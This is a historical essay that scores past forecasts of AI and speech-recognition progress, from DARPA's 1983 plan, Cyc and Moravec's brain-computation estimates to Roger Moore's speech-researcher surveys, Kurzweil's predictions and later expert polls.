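DARPA's forecasts for speech did best. In 1988 Kai-Fu Lee's Sphinx, a DARPA-funded system at Carnegie Mellon, recognised continuous sentences from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. It worked for speakers who were not in its training data, while the milestone allowed a system to adapt to each speaker. By the end of 1992, DARPA's contractors were testing recognisers on *Wall Street Journal* sentences read aloud by volunteers, with vocabularies of 5,000 and 20,000 words. With the larger vocabulary, the programs got more than a tenth of the words wrong. DARPA had set no acceptable error rate for speech, so the 1992 objective could be scored as either met or narrowly missed. By 1997 shops were selling continuous dictation software for home computers, at most five years later than forecast.

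DARPA had blamed the failures of earlier speech research on slow computers and a poor understanding of acoustic phonetics. Lee instead got most of his improvement from hidden Markov models, whose parameters he fitted to recordings. DARPA's plan did mention automated ways of acquiring knowledge about sounds and grammar, but statistical methods turned out to matter much more than DARPA had suggested.

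The vehicle was much further off. DARPA imagined it crossing up to 50 kilometres of country by itself at up to 60 km/h. The plan describes a university robot of the time that needed 15 minutes of computing for each metre it moved down a corridor. DARPA's test vehicle could follow a road by 1985 and make short, slow runs over open ground by 1987, and the agency wound the project down soon afterwards. In 2004 it offered a prize for a desert race of more than 200 kilometres, and no entrant got further than about 12 kilometres. Five vehicles finished a similar race in 2005, but they relied heavily on satellite positioning and laser rangefinders, so their success doesn't show that the vision objectives had been met. Engineers probably met those objectives during the 2010s, when trained networks became good at finding and following objects in video, which would make the 1992 objective about twenty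 or more years late.

DARPA's text-processing component was to sort messages, store the key events and retrieve relevant information with at least 95% accuracy. In the message-understanding contests that DARPA sponsored, the best programs of the early 1990s recovered little more than half of the details they were supposed to extract from news reports. In 1989, a year before the planning assistant was due, researchers still listed interactive problem-solving by voice as a grand challenge. Today's language models routinely hold such conversations and digest streams of text. If one dates this ability to the early 2020s, the 1990 and 1993 objectives were met about thirty years late.

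DARPA estimated that the vehicle's vision would eventually take a trillion operations per second, the 10,000-word speech system 20 billion, and natural language only one billion. Home computers could run such speech systems by 1997 with a few hundred million operations per second, so DARPA had overestimated speech by roughly a hundredfold. It underestimated language. GPT-3 performs about 350 billion operations, roughly two per parameter, for each fragment of text, which may be shorter than a word. DARPA's planners ranked language as needing the least computing power of the three abilities because they expected to supply the knowledge by hand, leaving the computer only to look things up and apply rules.

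### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japanese officials and researchers announced a rival programme in Tokyo in October 1981, and a new institute, ICOT, began ten years of work in 1982. Historians usually quote its translation target as a system with a 100,000-word vocabulary and 90% accuracy, with people correcting the remaining 10%. The planners also wanted computers that understood continuous speech from many different speakers.

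ICOT worked mostly on computers that ran logic programs on many processors at once. By 1992 it had working machines that were respectable engineering, but no translator or speech system of the kind in the announcement. "90% accuracy" is also a poor criterion, because it could refer to words, to sentences or to the share of the work left for a human editor. On the last reading, translation between Japanese and English probably reached the target some time after 2016, when Google and others switched to neural networks trained on existing translations. The forecast would then have been about 25 years too early, and the method that met it owed little to logic programming.

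American companies responded to the announcement by founding MCC, a research consortium based in Austin, Texas, where Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984.

### When Cyc would start to read

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, allowed "the coming decade" for building up Cyc's store of common sense. Lenat gave a fuller forecast in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), written with Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a pioneer of expert systems. Lenat and Feigenbaum argue that programs learn slowly because they know so little. In their account, people learn mostly at the edge of what they already know, by noticing that a new thing resembles an old one. A program that knows almost nothing has little to compare new things with, so somebody has to give it a large stock of knowledge first.

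Their plan therefore had three stages. People would hand-code a broad base of knowledge until the program could add to it faster by reading than they could by typing. The program would then read until it reached the frontier of human knowledge. After that, it would have to make discoveries through its own research. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought the hand-coding would take about ten years, two person-centuries of labour and $50 million, and that the reading might take another ten years. The result would be a system with "human-level breadth and depth of knowledge".

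They needed an estimate of how much a person knows, and they offered three, all near a million "frames" (a frame is a bundle of facts about one concept). Cyc's estimate was 30,000 encyclopedia articles with 30 frames each, or 900,000. A Japanese dictionary project had 200,000 words, with a frame per word for each of a few languages. Minsky supposed that people store about four lasting memories an hour until adulthood, which over 200,000 hours gives 800,000. The agreement is weak evidence because encyclopedia articles, dictionary entries and childhood memories are different units, and other units could easily have given a very different answer.

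The paper is unusually clear about how sure its authors were. They claim overwhelming evidence that programs need specific knowledge, strong evidence that they also need breadth, a moderate basis for the three stages, and only "suggestive evidence" that the programme could be carried out before 2000. The dates are slightly inconsistent, since two decades from 1984 end in 2004. A fair scorer would give them until about 2005 and treat finishing by the end of the century as a hope.

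In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) made a bolder forecast. Cyc then had about half a million entries. He expected ten times as many by the middle of 1990 and ten times as many again by the end of 1994, when it would become more efficient to let the system learn mostly on its own and from online texts. He jokingly answered the title's question with "September 1, 1994". The deadline had not changed since 1984, but his estimate of the knowledge required had grown from under a million frames two years earlier to tens of millions of facts and other items. These units don't match either, but the deadline looks more like a commitment than an estimate because it stayed the same despite such a large increase in the work.

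The crossover didn't happen in 1994. When Lenat (1995) described the project in *Communications of the ACM* the next year, people had entered about a million axioms by hand, against the 50 million entries that the 1989 schedule implied. They had put in about one person-century, half the 1987 budget, so a shortage of labour could explain the missed forecast at that point. That explanation gets weaker with time. After twenty years Cyc had a little over three million facts and rules, still mostly the work of trained specialists, and in 2009 its researchers were reporting a prototype that learned a few classes of rule from text. One later estimate puts the total labour at 2,000 person-years, ten times the 1987 budget.

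Software that learns from online text arrived roughly 25 years after Lenat's date, but nobody had primed it with a million frames. OpenAI trained GPT-3 directly on the text. Lenat and Feigenbaum had considered something like this and dismissed it. Their list of things that researchers with a taste for elegance wish were true includes "If only our neural net were big enough." They say the world isn't like that, because almost all the power is in the knowledge. They thought raw speed might be enough for a few tasks with a fixed standard of performance, such as beating every human at chess or understanding spoken words in real time, but they did not include reading and writing among these. Deep Blue proved them right about chess ten years later.

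The forecasters expected a machine to need common sense before it could acquire knowledge from text. Models like GPT-3 were trained on text first, and whatever common sense they have came from that training. This arguably isn't reading in the sense the forecasters meant. They wanted a program that would take in an article, connect it with what it knew and answer questions about what the writer had left unsaid, and training a network to predict the next word isn't obviously the same activity. But the comparison still applies because their forecast was about how a machine would get knowledge from text.

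The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith replied in "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia", published in 1991 alongside the journal version of Lenat and Feigenbaum's paper. He complained that they went straight from broad intuitions about knowledge to detailed engineering and skipped the hard questions in between, such as how a symbol gets its meaning and how that meaning depends on context and use. An encyclopedia, however large, doesn't understand its own articles. The criticism of Cyc holds up well, and the same questions about meaning apply to GPT-3. But Smith didn't make a dated forecast in this reply or predict that a network would succeed where Cyc had failed.

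### Moravec's arithmetic

In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) asked how fast a computer would have to be to be intelligent. His premise was that growth in computing power sets the pace for the development of intelligent machines. He based his estimate on the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists know fairly well what it does and robot-vision programmers had written code to do something similar.

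The calculation is short enough to follow in full. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, takes the million fibres of the optic nerve as a million detectors, each reporting an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image. The retina handles about ten such images a second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection. So the retina's work is worth

$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second,}$$

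or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre, the total is

$$10^9 \times 10^5 = 10^{14} \text{ instructions per second,}$$

or 100 million MIPS. He got a matching figure for memory by allowing one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses.

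The multiplication by 100,000 is the weak step. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres, so the ratio by volume could be as low as 30,000. His neuron counts, 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, give a ratio of only 1,000, which would reduce the total to $10^{12}$. The retina is also an early, orderly stage of vision, and nobody knew whether the tissue that handles language or planning does comparable work.

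The 1998 paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* used chess as an independent check on its estimate of the brain's computing power. Moravec rated Deep Blue as equivalent to a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for the whole brain, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. This check is weaker than it looks, because a ratio of a third or a three-hundredth could have seemed plausible too.

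To get a year, he extended the trend in the price of computing. In the 1970s he had charted the cost of a transistor falling a hundredfold every decade. A high-end desktop computer had reached 1,000 MIPS when Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, described the state of the art at the end of the 1990s. At the same rate, reaching 100 million MIPS would take

$$10 \times \frac{\log_{10}(10^8 / 10^3)}{\log_{10} 100} = 25 \text{ years,}$$

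which leads to about 2024. Moravec's own charts had more data and a changing rate, but the rough version lands in the same place. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, says that cheap machines would have the required hardware in the 2020s. The logarithm also explains why the crude biology does limited damage. An error of a hundredfold in the estimate for the brain moves the date by only ten years.

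His forecasts had changed a good deal by then. According to the chronology he wrote in 2004, he estimated in 1974 that the requirement was a trillion operations per second, and thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect enough chips in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he instead expected a supercomputer to meet the requirement in about 20 years. For his 1988 book *Mind Children* he raised the requirement to 10 trillion, and expected a $10,000 machine to meet it by about 2020 or 2030. The 1998 revision raised it again, to 100 trillion, in a $1,000 machine by about 2030. This account is retrospective, though not flattering, since he remembers his early dates as badly wrong.

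Moravec's hardware forecast held up well, except on memory. In 2022 Nvidia began selling a graphics card for about $1,600 that performs roughly 80 trillion calculations per second at ordinary precision. That is close to the speed he forecast for that decade, $10^{14}$ calculations per second, and close to the price he named. But he expected computers to keep having about a megabyte of memory for each MIPS, which would give a machine matching the brain 100,000 gigabytes. The Nvidia card has 24 gigabytes.

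GPT-3 needed far more computing to train than to run, and Moravec's unit makes it easy to see how much more. Writing ten fragments of text a second, which is faster than people talk, takes about $3.5 \times 10^{12}$ operations per second, or 3.5% of his estimate for one brain. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gives the training computation as about $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ operations. A single machine with the power of Moravec's brain would need

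$$\frac{3.14 \times 10^{23}}{10^{14}} \approx 3 \times 10^{9} \text{ seconds,}$$

or about a hundred years.

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power covers only the running of a finished mind, but his 1998 chapter also discussed training. He noted that as programs had grown to tens of millions of bytes, most of their content had come to be learned from examples. He expected big computers "at the factory", perhaps with 1,000 times the power of anything that could fit in a robot, to work through large training sets and copy the results into many cheaper machines. A factory computer 1,000 times as powerful as his brain estimate would finish GPT-3's training in 36 days. His factory account describes how companies build and distribute language models better than anything in DARPA's plan or Lenat's papers.

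His calculation didn't cover how much text or how many pictures a machine would need, or where they would come from. He also assumed that efficient programs for everything the brain does would be available by the time the hardware was cheap. Such programs already existed for the retina but not for language, and the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, dates from 2017.

Moravec was also wrong about the economics. In 1998 the best supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of his target, but he thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when "original-model humans" were plentiful. He expected AI to have to wait for cheap computers. Instead, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a large and expensive cluster, because a company can sell one trained model to millions of customers. Moravec had himself described copying trained software, but he didn't conclude that it would pay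 for the supercomputer.

Moravec gave separate dates for hardware and intelligence. He expected cheap hardware in the 2020s, but *Rise of the Robots* gives 2050 as the date for machines that would start to rival human intelligence, so he allowed a couple of decades for the programs to catch up. He should get credit for the hardware date, and it is too early to judge the other.

### The sceptics, and one connectionist

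Forecasts that something won't happen are harder to collect, because sceptics seldom give a date. The best-known sceptic was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, who attacked the field in a 1965 report and then in the book *What Computers Can't Do*. Muehlhauser expected to dislike the report, but after reading it he thought it had been largely right about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. He adds that he'll never know how it reads to someone who hasn't seen the following fifty years. He also notes that Dreyfus often says a thing is impossible for a "digital computer" when the context shows that he means a computer running the AI techniques of the day.

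How he scores depends on how that ambiguity is resolved. Dreyfus reissued the book in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*, with a new introduction in which he treated rule-based AI as a failing research programme and doubted that Cyc's facts would ever add up to common sense. If his claim is that hand-written rules won't produce fluent language, it has held up for more than thirty years. He was more open-minded about neural networks, but he argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared much of the brain's structure, as well as people's needs and bodies. GPT-3 has none of these, yet it can continue a story or a joke in ways that readers recognise as apt. On a strict reading, this counts against him. A defender could reply that answers like the one about the Golden Gate Bridge are exactly the mistakes a network without a body would make.

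Terry Winograd had more standing inside the field, since he had written one of the most admired language programs of the early 1970s. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores argued that understanding language depends on a shared background and on commitments between people, neither of which a programmer can fully write down. Their claim is about what understanding is, so no text a program produces could refute it, including GPT-3's good paragraphs. But the book gave readers in 1986 no reason to expect that a program would write so well.

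Working researchers were often pessimistic about the near future, and their forecasts have a good record. In 1984, less than a year after DARPA's plan, Drew McDermott opened a panel discussion by warning that inflated expectations could end in an "AI Winter". The same year, an article in *Fortune* reported that Minsky and the language researcher Roger Schank thought expert systems rested largely on 20-year-old programming techniques. It also described systems for "information fusion", which would gather and synthesise information from many sources, as almost certainly "years and years away". DARPA had listed information fusion among its intended capabilities, though it admitted that the work was at an early stage. The market for expert systems did collapse within a few years, so the cautious forecasts were right about the 1980s, but they did not cover the 2020s.

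Dated forecasts from people working on neural networks are especially hard to find. The nearest thing is a 1988 essay in the journal *Daedalus* by David Waltz, who had moved from symbolic AI towards connectionism, as neural-network research was then called. Muehlhauser counts three forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and this one by Waltz. All three came from comparing the trend in computing power with an estimate for the brain, so they can't be treated as independent opinions. Waltz also had a commercial interest in the idea that AI needed more computing, because he worked for Thinking Machines, a company that sold massively parallel computers, though he may have been right anyway.

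### Who left a forecast behind

Later collections of predictions are larger, but they don't fill the gap. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it between 15 and 25 years after the date of the prediction, and experts' dates were much like everyone else's. So few of the predictions come from the 1980s that this pattern is weak evidence about that decade, though readers often take it as proof that AI is always twenty years away. Lenat and Feigenbaum's forecast of two decades fits the pattern, but Moravec's 1988 forecast, which looked some thirty or forty years ahead, does not.

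Contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the dangers of AI, had gathered the predictions. Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, acknowledges that this affected the sample. He sorts 65 forecasts by source and finds that about 70% come from three groups: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He lists the remainder as 29, probably a slip for 19, which fits both the total and the percentage. The collectors found many of the forecasts among people they already knew, and he suspects that a search starting from the machine-learning community would have produced a rather different set.

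The famously optimistic dated forecasts of the field's first years also came from a handful of prominent people, such as Minsky and Herbert Simon. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications do not discuss how fast the field would advance. He thinks most of the forecasters' colleagues may have been more sceptical but had less reason to say so in print. After about 1973, when the early forecasts had clearly failed, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility.

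Neither surveys nor published lists of dated predictions, such as Ray Kurzweil's, show what the ordinary AI researcher of 1985 expected, although surveys do reach some people who never volunteered a date. A researcher who thought then that fluent machine prose was a century away had nothing to gain by publishing that opinion, and one who spent the decade improving a parser without ever considering the question left no forecast.

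## Scoring the forecasts: the 1997 speech survey and other recorded predictions

In 1997, about 180 speech researchers met in Santa Barbara, California, for a workshop on Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding (ASRU), and 81 of them filled in a form about the future of their field. The form listed twelve possible events, and respondents wrote the year they expected each to happen, or an X for "never". These forms show what working researchers expected better than any published list does.

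### The 1997 form

The British speech researcher Roger Moore surveyed attendees at the ASRU workshop in 1997, which looked like a very good year for speech recognition. In *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*, Moore (2005) recalls that the first commercial program for continuous dictation had surprised everyone in April, and that IBM had released a competitor in June. The survey answers were nevertheless pessimistic. The researchers discussed them at the workshop, worried about how funding agencies might react, and agreed not to publish. The results came out eight years later, together with those of a second survey, so anyone who collected published forecasts in 2000 would have missed them. This is only one case, but it is a reason to suspect that the published record of the 1990s leans towards optimism.

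Most speech engineers already relied on corpus-based learning, so the respondents were not typical AI researchers. At an earlier workshop in the same series, in 1985, Fred Jelinek of IBM remarked that his system improved every time he fired a linguist. The respondents worked with the direct ancestors of GPT-3, which gave them a better chance than most of foreseeing it.

Some respondents were joking. One gave 1984 as the year when speech research would no longer be needed. Another answered every question with "in 10 years", adding that this answer had been valid 25 years earlier and would stay valid for the next 25.

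Answers like these make the averages unreliable. Statement 6 was that someone could talk on the telephone with an automatic system for more than ten minutes without realising it wasn't human. The mean answer was 2128, but one person wrote 4001. About 57 people gave a year, and without that single answer the mean would be

$$\frac{57 \times 2128 - 4001}{56} \approx 2095$$

The median was 2050. Moore's later papers appear to count "never" as later than any year, since the median becomes "never" once more than half the respondents choose that answer. The median therefore includes the 30% who thought statement 6 would never come true, while the mean excludes them.

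### Five surveys in 24 years

Moore repeated the survey every six years, with the same twelve statements and some new ones. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) gives the combined results for the original twelve.

| | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forms returned | 81 | 105 | 127 | 61 | 21 |
| Median year | 2010 | 2020 | 2028 | 2025 | 2030 |
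| Years ahead | 13 | 17 | 19 | 10 | 9 |
| "Never" | 17% | 22% | 28% | 17% | 2% |

In the first twelve years, the median forecast moved 18 years further away. Researchers were losing confidence, not just placing everything a fixed distance into the future. Moore (2011), in *Progress and prospects for speech technology*, concluded that the future was generally no nearer than before, which understated the shift. In the 2009 survey, people who had spent longer in the field were neither more nor less optimistic than newcomers.

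The trend then reversed. Between 2009 and 2021 the median moved only two years, and "never" almost disappeared. The 2021 results call for caution because only 21 people responded, so each counts for nearly 5%. The workshop took place online during the pandemic, and the organisers struggled to get responses. Of the respondents, 62% gave their names, against 4% in 2003, and people willing to sign a forecast may be unusually confident. But the answers of the 61 respondents in 2015 had already moved in the same direction, so the shift in opinion was probably real, though its size is uncertain.

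For statement 6, the median was 2050 in 1997, 2003 and 2009. Most of the other medians moved later over that period, so 2050 looks like a round number meaning "a long way off". The median then fell to 2035 in 2015 and 2030 in 2021, and the share answering "never" dropped from 36% to 5% and then to zero. These changes came before ChatGPT was released. Moore and Marxer suggest that Apple's voice assistant Siri, launched in 2011, and the success of deep neural networks explain the earlier part of the shift.

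The published tables contain at least one error. For statement 3, on television captions, Moore and Marxer list the 1997 median as 2010 but give its distance from 1997 as "+3" instead of "+13".

### When the twelve events happened

Scoring these forecasts requires deciding what would count as fulfilling each one. Several are predictions that something will be "common" or "the norm", and a working product alone doesn't fulfill them. Where two readings are reasonable, the table gives a range.

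| Statement | 1997 median | "Never" | When it happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dictation on over half of new PCs | 2000 | 0% | about 2007 | 7 years too early |
| 2. Most telephone menus accept speech | 2002 | 3% | 2018–2021 | 16–19 too early |
| 3. TV captions automatic and pervasive | 2010 | 8% | 2025 or later | at least 15 too early |
| 4. Voice recognition common at home | 2007 | 4% | 2015–2021 | 8–14 too early |
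| 5. Airline booking by automatic voice the norm | 2007 | 5% | not by 2026 | at least 19 too early |
| 6. Ten minutes on the phone without noticing a machine | 2050 | 30% | about 2025 | about 25 too late |
| 7. Voice control in cars as common as power windows | 2007 | 8% | 2020 or later | at least 13 too early |
| 8. No more need for speech research | never | 53% | not by 2026 | right so far |
| 9. Hoarseness a leading cause of absence from work | never | 68% | not by 2026 | right so far |
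| 10. Courts and parliaments transcribed automatically | 2020 | 6% | not by 2026 | at least 6 too early |
| 11. Court rejects a voice recording because nobody can tell if it is real | 2020 | 8% | 2025 or later | at least 5 too early |
| 12. Recognition as accurate as an average transcriber | 2020 | 9% | 2017–2022 | 3 too late to 2 too early |

Read literally, Statement 1 requires only that the PCs "have dictation on them". Microsoft built dictation into Windows Vista, released to the public in January 2007, and most new PCs soon came with it. Yet the respondents in 2009 gave a median of 2015, perhaps because they were thinking of dictation that people used. The literal reading is fairer to the people at the 1997 workshop, many of whom were sure that most PCs would get dictation but unsure how many owners would want it.

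Nobody seems to have a proper count for telephone menus, and the dates come from the survey respondents. In 2015 their median date was still three years away, and in 2021 it was the current year. Home voice recognition has a clearer history. According to a timeline on Moore's website, *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, Amazon unveiled its Echo speaker in November 2014 and put it on general sale in June 2015. The general sale is the earliest reasonable date for "commonly available". Moore and Marxer treat the statement as having come true by 2021.

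The predictions about captions and cars are harder to score. Google's Chrome browser has been able to caption almost any speech since 2021, but broadcasters still employ people to caption some live programmes. Most new cars now accept spoken commands, at least through a connected phone, though power windows are even more common. Japan's House of Representatives has used speech recognition for its official record since 2011, with human editors correcting the draft. If that counts as automatic transcription, statement 10 came true early in one parliament, but it isn't general practice.

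The forecast for airline booking failed for a different reason. Moore and Marxer (2016), reporting on the first four surveys, found that respondents had come to see the web as an easier way to book a flight. The share who said that booking by voice would never be the norm had risen from 5% in 1997 to 41%. The 1997 respondents had misjudged what speech recognition would compete with, though not necessarily the technology itself.

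No widely reported ruling fits statement 11 exactly. The closest came in September 2025, when a Californian judge threw out a housing case after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a fake video of a witness. But she decided that the video was fake, and the statement requires a court that can't tell. The error is five years if this case counts and larger if it doesn't.

The choice of recordings and listeners matters most for statement 12. In August 2017 Microsoft claimed to have matched human transcribers on a standard set of recorded telephone conversations. The 2021 respondents knew about this claim and still put the date at 2030. They presumably had noisy rooms and strong accents in mind, for which 2022 is a more plausible date. The 1997 median of 2020 was very good, since it falls within three years of both 2017 and 2022.

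Statement 6 can be scored by at least three standards. Read literally, "it is possible" requires only that one inattentive caller be fooled, and one respondent in 1997 expected that by 1998. Google's Duplex system sounded human in 2018, but it made short calls to places like restaurants. A stricter standard requires that a typical caller, not warned about machines, usually fails to notice for ten minutes. Long pauses used to give such systems away, because one program transcribed the speech, a second wrote the reply and a third read it out. OpenAI's GPT-4o, announced in May 2024, handles speech directly, and the company put its average delay at about a third of a second, close to a person's. Participants in a 2025 experiment also mistook a language model for a human in typed conversations of five minutes. Neither is a ten-minute telephone test, so "about 2025" is a judgement, but even if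 the event happened as late as 2030, the 1997 median of 2050 would be 20 years too late. That median could still be right only under a third standard, which requires the listener to be a suspicious expert.

### Were the adoption dates too early and the conversation date too late?

Seven of the twelve statements (1 to 5, 7 and 10) are about adoption. All seven median forecasts were too early, by at least twelve years on average, taking the smallest error in each row. The evidence for this half of the pattern is solid. The other half depends on statement 6 alone, because the median for the other clear capability statement, on transcription, was almost exactly right.

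How far ahead the forecasts looked could also explain the pattern. A forecast made in 1997 for 2007 can be at most ten years too late, but it can be too early by any amount. A forecast for 2050 can be up to 53 years too late. Events that people expect soon therefore tend to arrive later than forecast, and events they expect in the distant future tend to arrive earlier, whatever the events are. The 1997 data fit this explanation just as well, since the dates before 2011 were far too early, the dates of 2020 were roughly right or somewhat early, and the date of 2050 was much too late. A distant adoption forecast would help to distinguish the two explanations. In 2003 the respondents gave 2043 as the date for doing most routine business with a virtual person, but it is too soon to score that forecast.

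The 2003 survey added more useful statements about methods. One was that most speech recognisers would completely abandon n-grams, the word counts behind IBM's early language model. The median answer was 2100, and 47% of respondents said never. Those who gave a year averaged 2022. For abandoning hidden Markov models, the median was 2040, and 41% said never. By 2022 OpenAI had released Whisper, a widely used recogniser that relies on neither technique. It is hard to count how many systems have abandoned these methods, but a large minority of specialists had ruled out a change that was well under way within twenty years.

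This supports Davis's claim that how the new programs were built was more surprising than what they did. In 2003 these researchers thought a translating telephone was more likely than the field giving up n-grams, and only 6% said the telephone would never exist.

### Kurzweil and the speech researchers

Six of the statements added in 2003 came from Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had founded a speech-recognition company in the 1980s. He had published predictions with specific dates in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), so Moore could ask the workshop attendees about the same events and compare their answers with Kurzweil's.

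| Event | Kurzweil | Researchers in 2003 | "Never" | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most text created by speech recognition | 2009 | 2100 | 47% | not by 2026 |
| Answering machine that converses with callers | 2000s | 2015 | 10% | on some phones from 2018 |
| Most routine business done with a virtual person | 2009 | 2043 | 25% | not by 2026 |
| Telephones that translate between callers | 2000s | 2030 | 6% | 2014–2024 |
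| Most computing through gestures and spoken conversation | 2019 | 2053 | 37% | not by 2026 |
| Pocket listening machines for people with hearing loss | 2019 | 2020 | 3% | about 2019 |

Kurzweil's adoption dates were far too early, and the researchers were right to doubt them. Translated calls arrived between Kurzweil's date and the researchers'. Microsoft began offering them through Skype in December 2014, and Samsung started selling phones that translate ordinary calls in 2024. If "the 2000s" ended in 2009, Kurzweil was 5 to 15 years too early, and the researchers were 6 to 16 years too late. In 2021, seven years after Skype users could do this in some form, the researchers' successors gave a median of 2034, so they probably had in mind much better translation than the statement required.

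Scores for Kurzweil's longer lists depend heavily on who does the scoring. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) had nine volunteers judge 172 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers rated 30% true and 57% false. Kurzweil himself counted 102 of 108 correct (94%), or 127 of 147 (86%) on a longer list.

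Part of the gap depends on what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which gave Kurzweil credit for predicting that local roads would stay mostly the same. Other readers of the results pointed out that Kurzweil uses "typical" for things that most people would only call common, and that the volunteers may not have known about recent products. These explanations could account for some disagreements, but they seem unlikely to explain the full difference between 42% and 94%.

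Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that volunteers judged 24% true or weakly true and 67% false or weakly false. Many of the failures concerned virtual reality. But his guesses about software held up better than the total suggests. A reader of the earlier grading observed in 2020 that live captions and translation apps had become good only in the previous few years, and that nobody extrapolating from the n-gram systems of 1999 would have predicted them. In the 1990s, when many researchers had lost interest in neural networks, Kurzweil also correctly predicted that massively parallel ones would be in wide use by 2019.

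### Polls about human-level machines

Other surveys asked about intelligence in general, and their answers are much harder to score. The earliest is from 1972, when the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at adult human level. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints his results as percentages: 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. These add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people. If so, 18 of the 62 expected human-level machines by about 1992 and were wrong. Another 19 expected them around 2022, when Davis and his friends were arguing about whether GPT-3 was close to that level.

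Researchers were more pessimistic by 2006. Attendees at that year's AI@50 conference at Dartmouth College included the surviving founders of the field, other prominent researchers and graduate students. Asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% said in more than fifty years, 41% said never, and only 18% said within fifty years. The question was demanding, since a machine that lacked even one aspect would fail.

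Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013, and 170 people answered. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 a machine could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. Respondents could also pick any number of research approaches that they thought would contribute most. About 48% picked cognitive science, 40% neural networks and 36% large datasets, though the last two would later be the main ingredients of GPT-3.

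Around the same time, the economist Robin Hanson asked about a dozen experienced AI researchers how far their own specialty had come towards human ability in the previous twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way. At that rate, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years in total. Hanson's sample was small and informal, but the researchers had been working since about 1990 and were describing subjects they knew well. If they were representative, veterans of the period saw no sign of anything like GPT-3 less than a decade before it appeared.

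Researchers have since run larger surveys and tried to make the wording less vague, with limited success. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016. Some were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 45 years. Others were asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 122 years. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so the 77-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled opinion and made up an answer on the spot.

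The survey's 32 narrower milestones are more precise, but still hard to score. One requires a machine to handle telephone banking "without annoying customers more than humans", and another requires a recording that an expert listener can't tell from a voice actor. Scott Alexander tried to score all 32 in 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He judged that the 2016 panel had been too early on six and too late on six, and praised it for naming 2023 as the year in which AI would write a good high-school history essay. But Grace and colleagues, who combined the answers differently, give 2026 for that milestone. Alexander also marks the transcription of accented speech as achieved in 2022 in one table and as not yet achieved in another, and his version of the milestone omits the original's requirement of a noisy environment. Since even a careful scorer can be inconsistent about a current technology,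 errors of two or three years in such tables don't mean much.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022. This time, by Alexander's scoring, nine milestones had arrived earlier than the panel expected and none later. The panel put winning at championship poker in 2027, although a program had beaten top professionals in 2019. The speech researchers of 2009 had made the same kind of mistake about dictation on PCs. Experts don't always know what machines can already do. ChatGPT reached five other milestones three months after the survey closed, and the researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years. By late 2023 a larger panel put the date for machines that could do every task at 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2022 panel had.

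### How good are long-range forecasts of other technologies?

Published success rates range from 14% to about 80%, and much of the difference may come from the scoring. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory assessed 81 forecasts from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020 and reported an average accuracy of 76%. Accuracy was 87% for information technology and 65% for weapons, vehicles and other physical technology. They cite an earlier study by Albright, who found that about 80% of the computing and communications forecasts made in 1967 for 2000 were right, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Albright's explanation is that the price of computing had been falling steadily, so forecasters had a trend to extend. Moravec's hardware forecast also succeeded by extending this trend.

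At the other end, Fye and colleagues found in 2013 that only 14% of forecasts made more than ten years ahead had succeeded. They required the event to happen close to the predicted year, within 30% of the forecast's length on either side:

$$|\text{actual year} - \text{predicted year}| \le 0.3 \times (\text{predicted year} - \text{year of forecast})$$

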